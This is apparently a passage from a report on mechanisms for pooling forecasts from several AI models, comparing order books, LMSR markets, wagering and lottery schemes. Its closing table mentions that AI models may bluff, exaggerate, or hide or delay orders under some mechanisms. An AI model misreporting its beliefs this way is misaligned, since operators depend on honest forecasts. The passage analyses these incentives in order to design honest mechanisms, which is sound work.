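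In a market of ten careful AI models, there may be no one who overpays, so the order book could stay nearly empty without a subsidy. Aldridge concludes that an automated market maker is worth its cost when there are few people to trade with. Moallemi and colleagues make the same case for obscure or short-lived questions, where traders can't be expected to post prices continuously. Most questions an operator would write for its own models are of this kind.

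An order book's price is also harder to read as a probability. The usual estimate is the midpoint between the best offers to buy and sell, but *Semantic Non-Fungibility and Violations of the Law of One Price* (2026) warns that this midpoint partly reflects how the book works. With three or more outcomes, a platform often runs a separate book for each, and nothing forces their prices to add up to $1, as an LMSR's always do. Zang and colleagues examined 16,036 sets of books on Polymarket, each covering two to ten outcomes. Buying Yes on every outcome cost about 10 cents more with ten outcomes than with two, almost entirely because the gaps between buy and sell offers were wider. The midpoints added up to about $1 when averaged over a market's life, so rescaling them would usually change little.

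### Matching the mechanism to the models

An LMSR is the best choice when a few models have different private evidence and can draw inferences from prices. If they can't draw those inferences, WALLA is a sensible alternative when one model usually has more information than the rest, though it won't combine several pieces of evidence. When the models mostly use the same news, a weighted average costs less to run and may be just as accurate, and Weighted-Score Update can set the weights if the services want influence.

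| Mechanism | Honesty | Aggregation | Cost to the operator | Models that plan ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple average, no reward | No incentive either way | Averages opinions | Running the models | Nothing to gain, unless they have outside stakes |
| LMSR market | Best for myopic traders with enough money | Can pool separate evidence if traders understand the prices | At most b ln N with equal opening prices | May wait or bluff if they can trade again |
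| Weighted-score wagers | Best if the others' stakes reveal nothing about the answer | Average weighted by stakes, which are all or nothing | None | One report per question, so no waiting |
| WALLA | Best whatever the others do | Average weighted by expected advantage | Bounded, often small | No waiting; proof covers one question at a time |
| Best score wins | Rewards exaggeration | Picks one model | One prize | Can take more risk when behind |
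| ELF lottery | Best if events are independent | Picks one model, after very many events | One prize | Remain honest |
| Weighted-Score Update | Best for influence on the next question | Nearly matches the best single model over time | No payouts, only influence | Known gains from misreporting are negligible |
| Komiyama and colleagues' lottery | Best if questions are independent | Follows one model at a time and learns slowly | No payouts, only influence | Remain honest |
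| Order book | No general guarantee | Can pool evidence if there are enough traders | No subsidy | Can hide or delay their orders |
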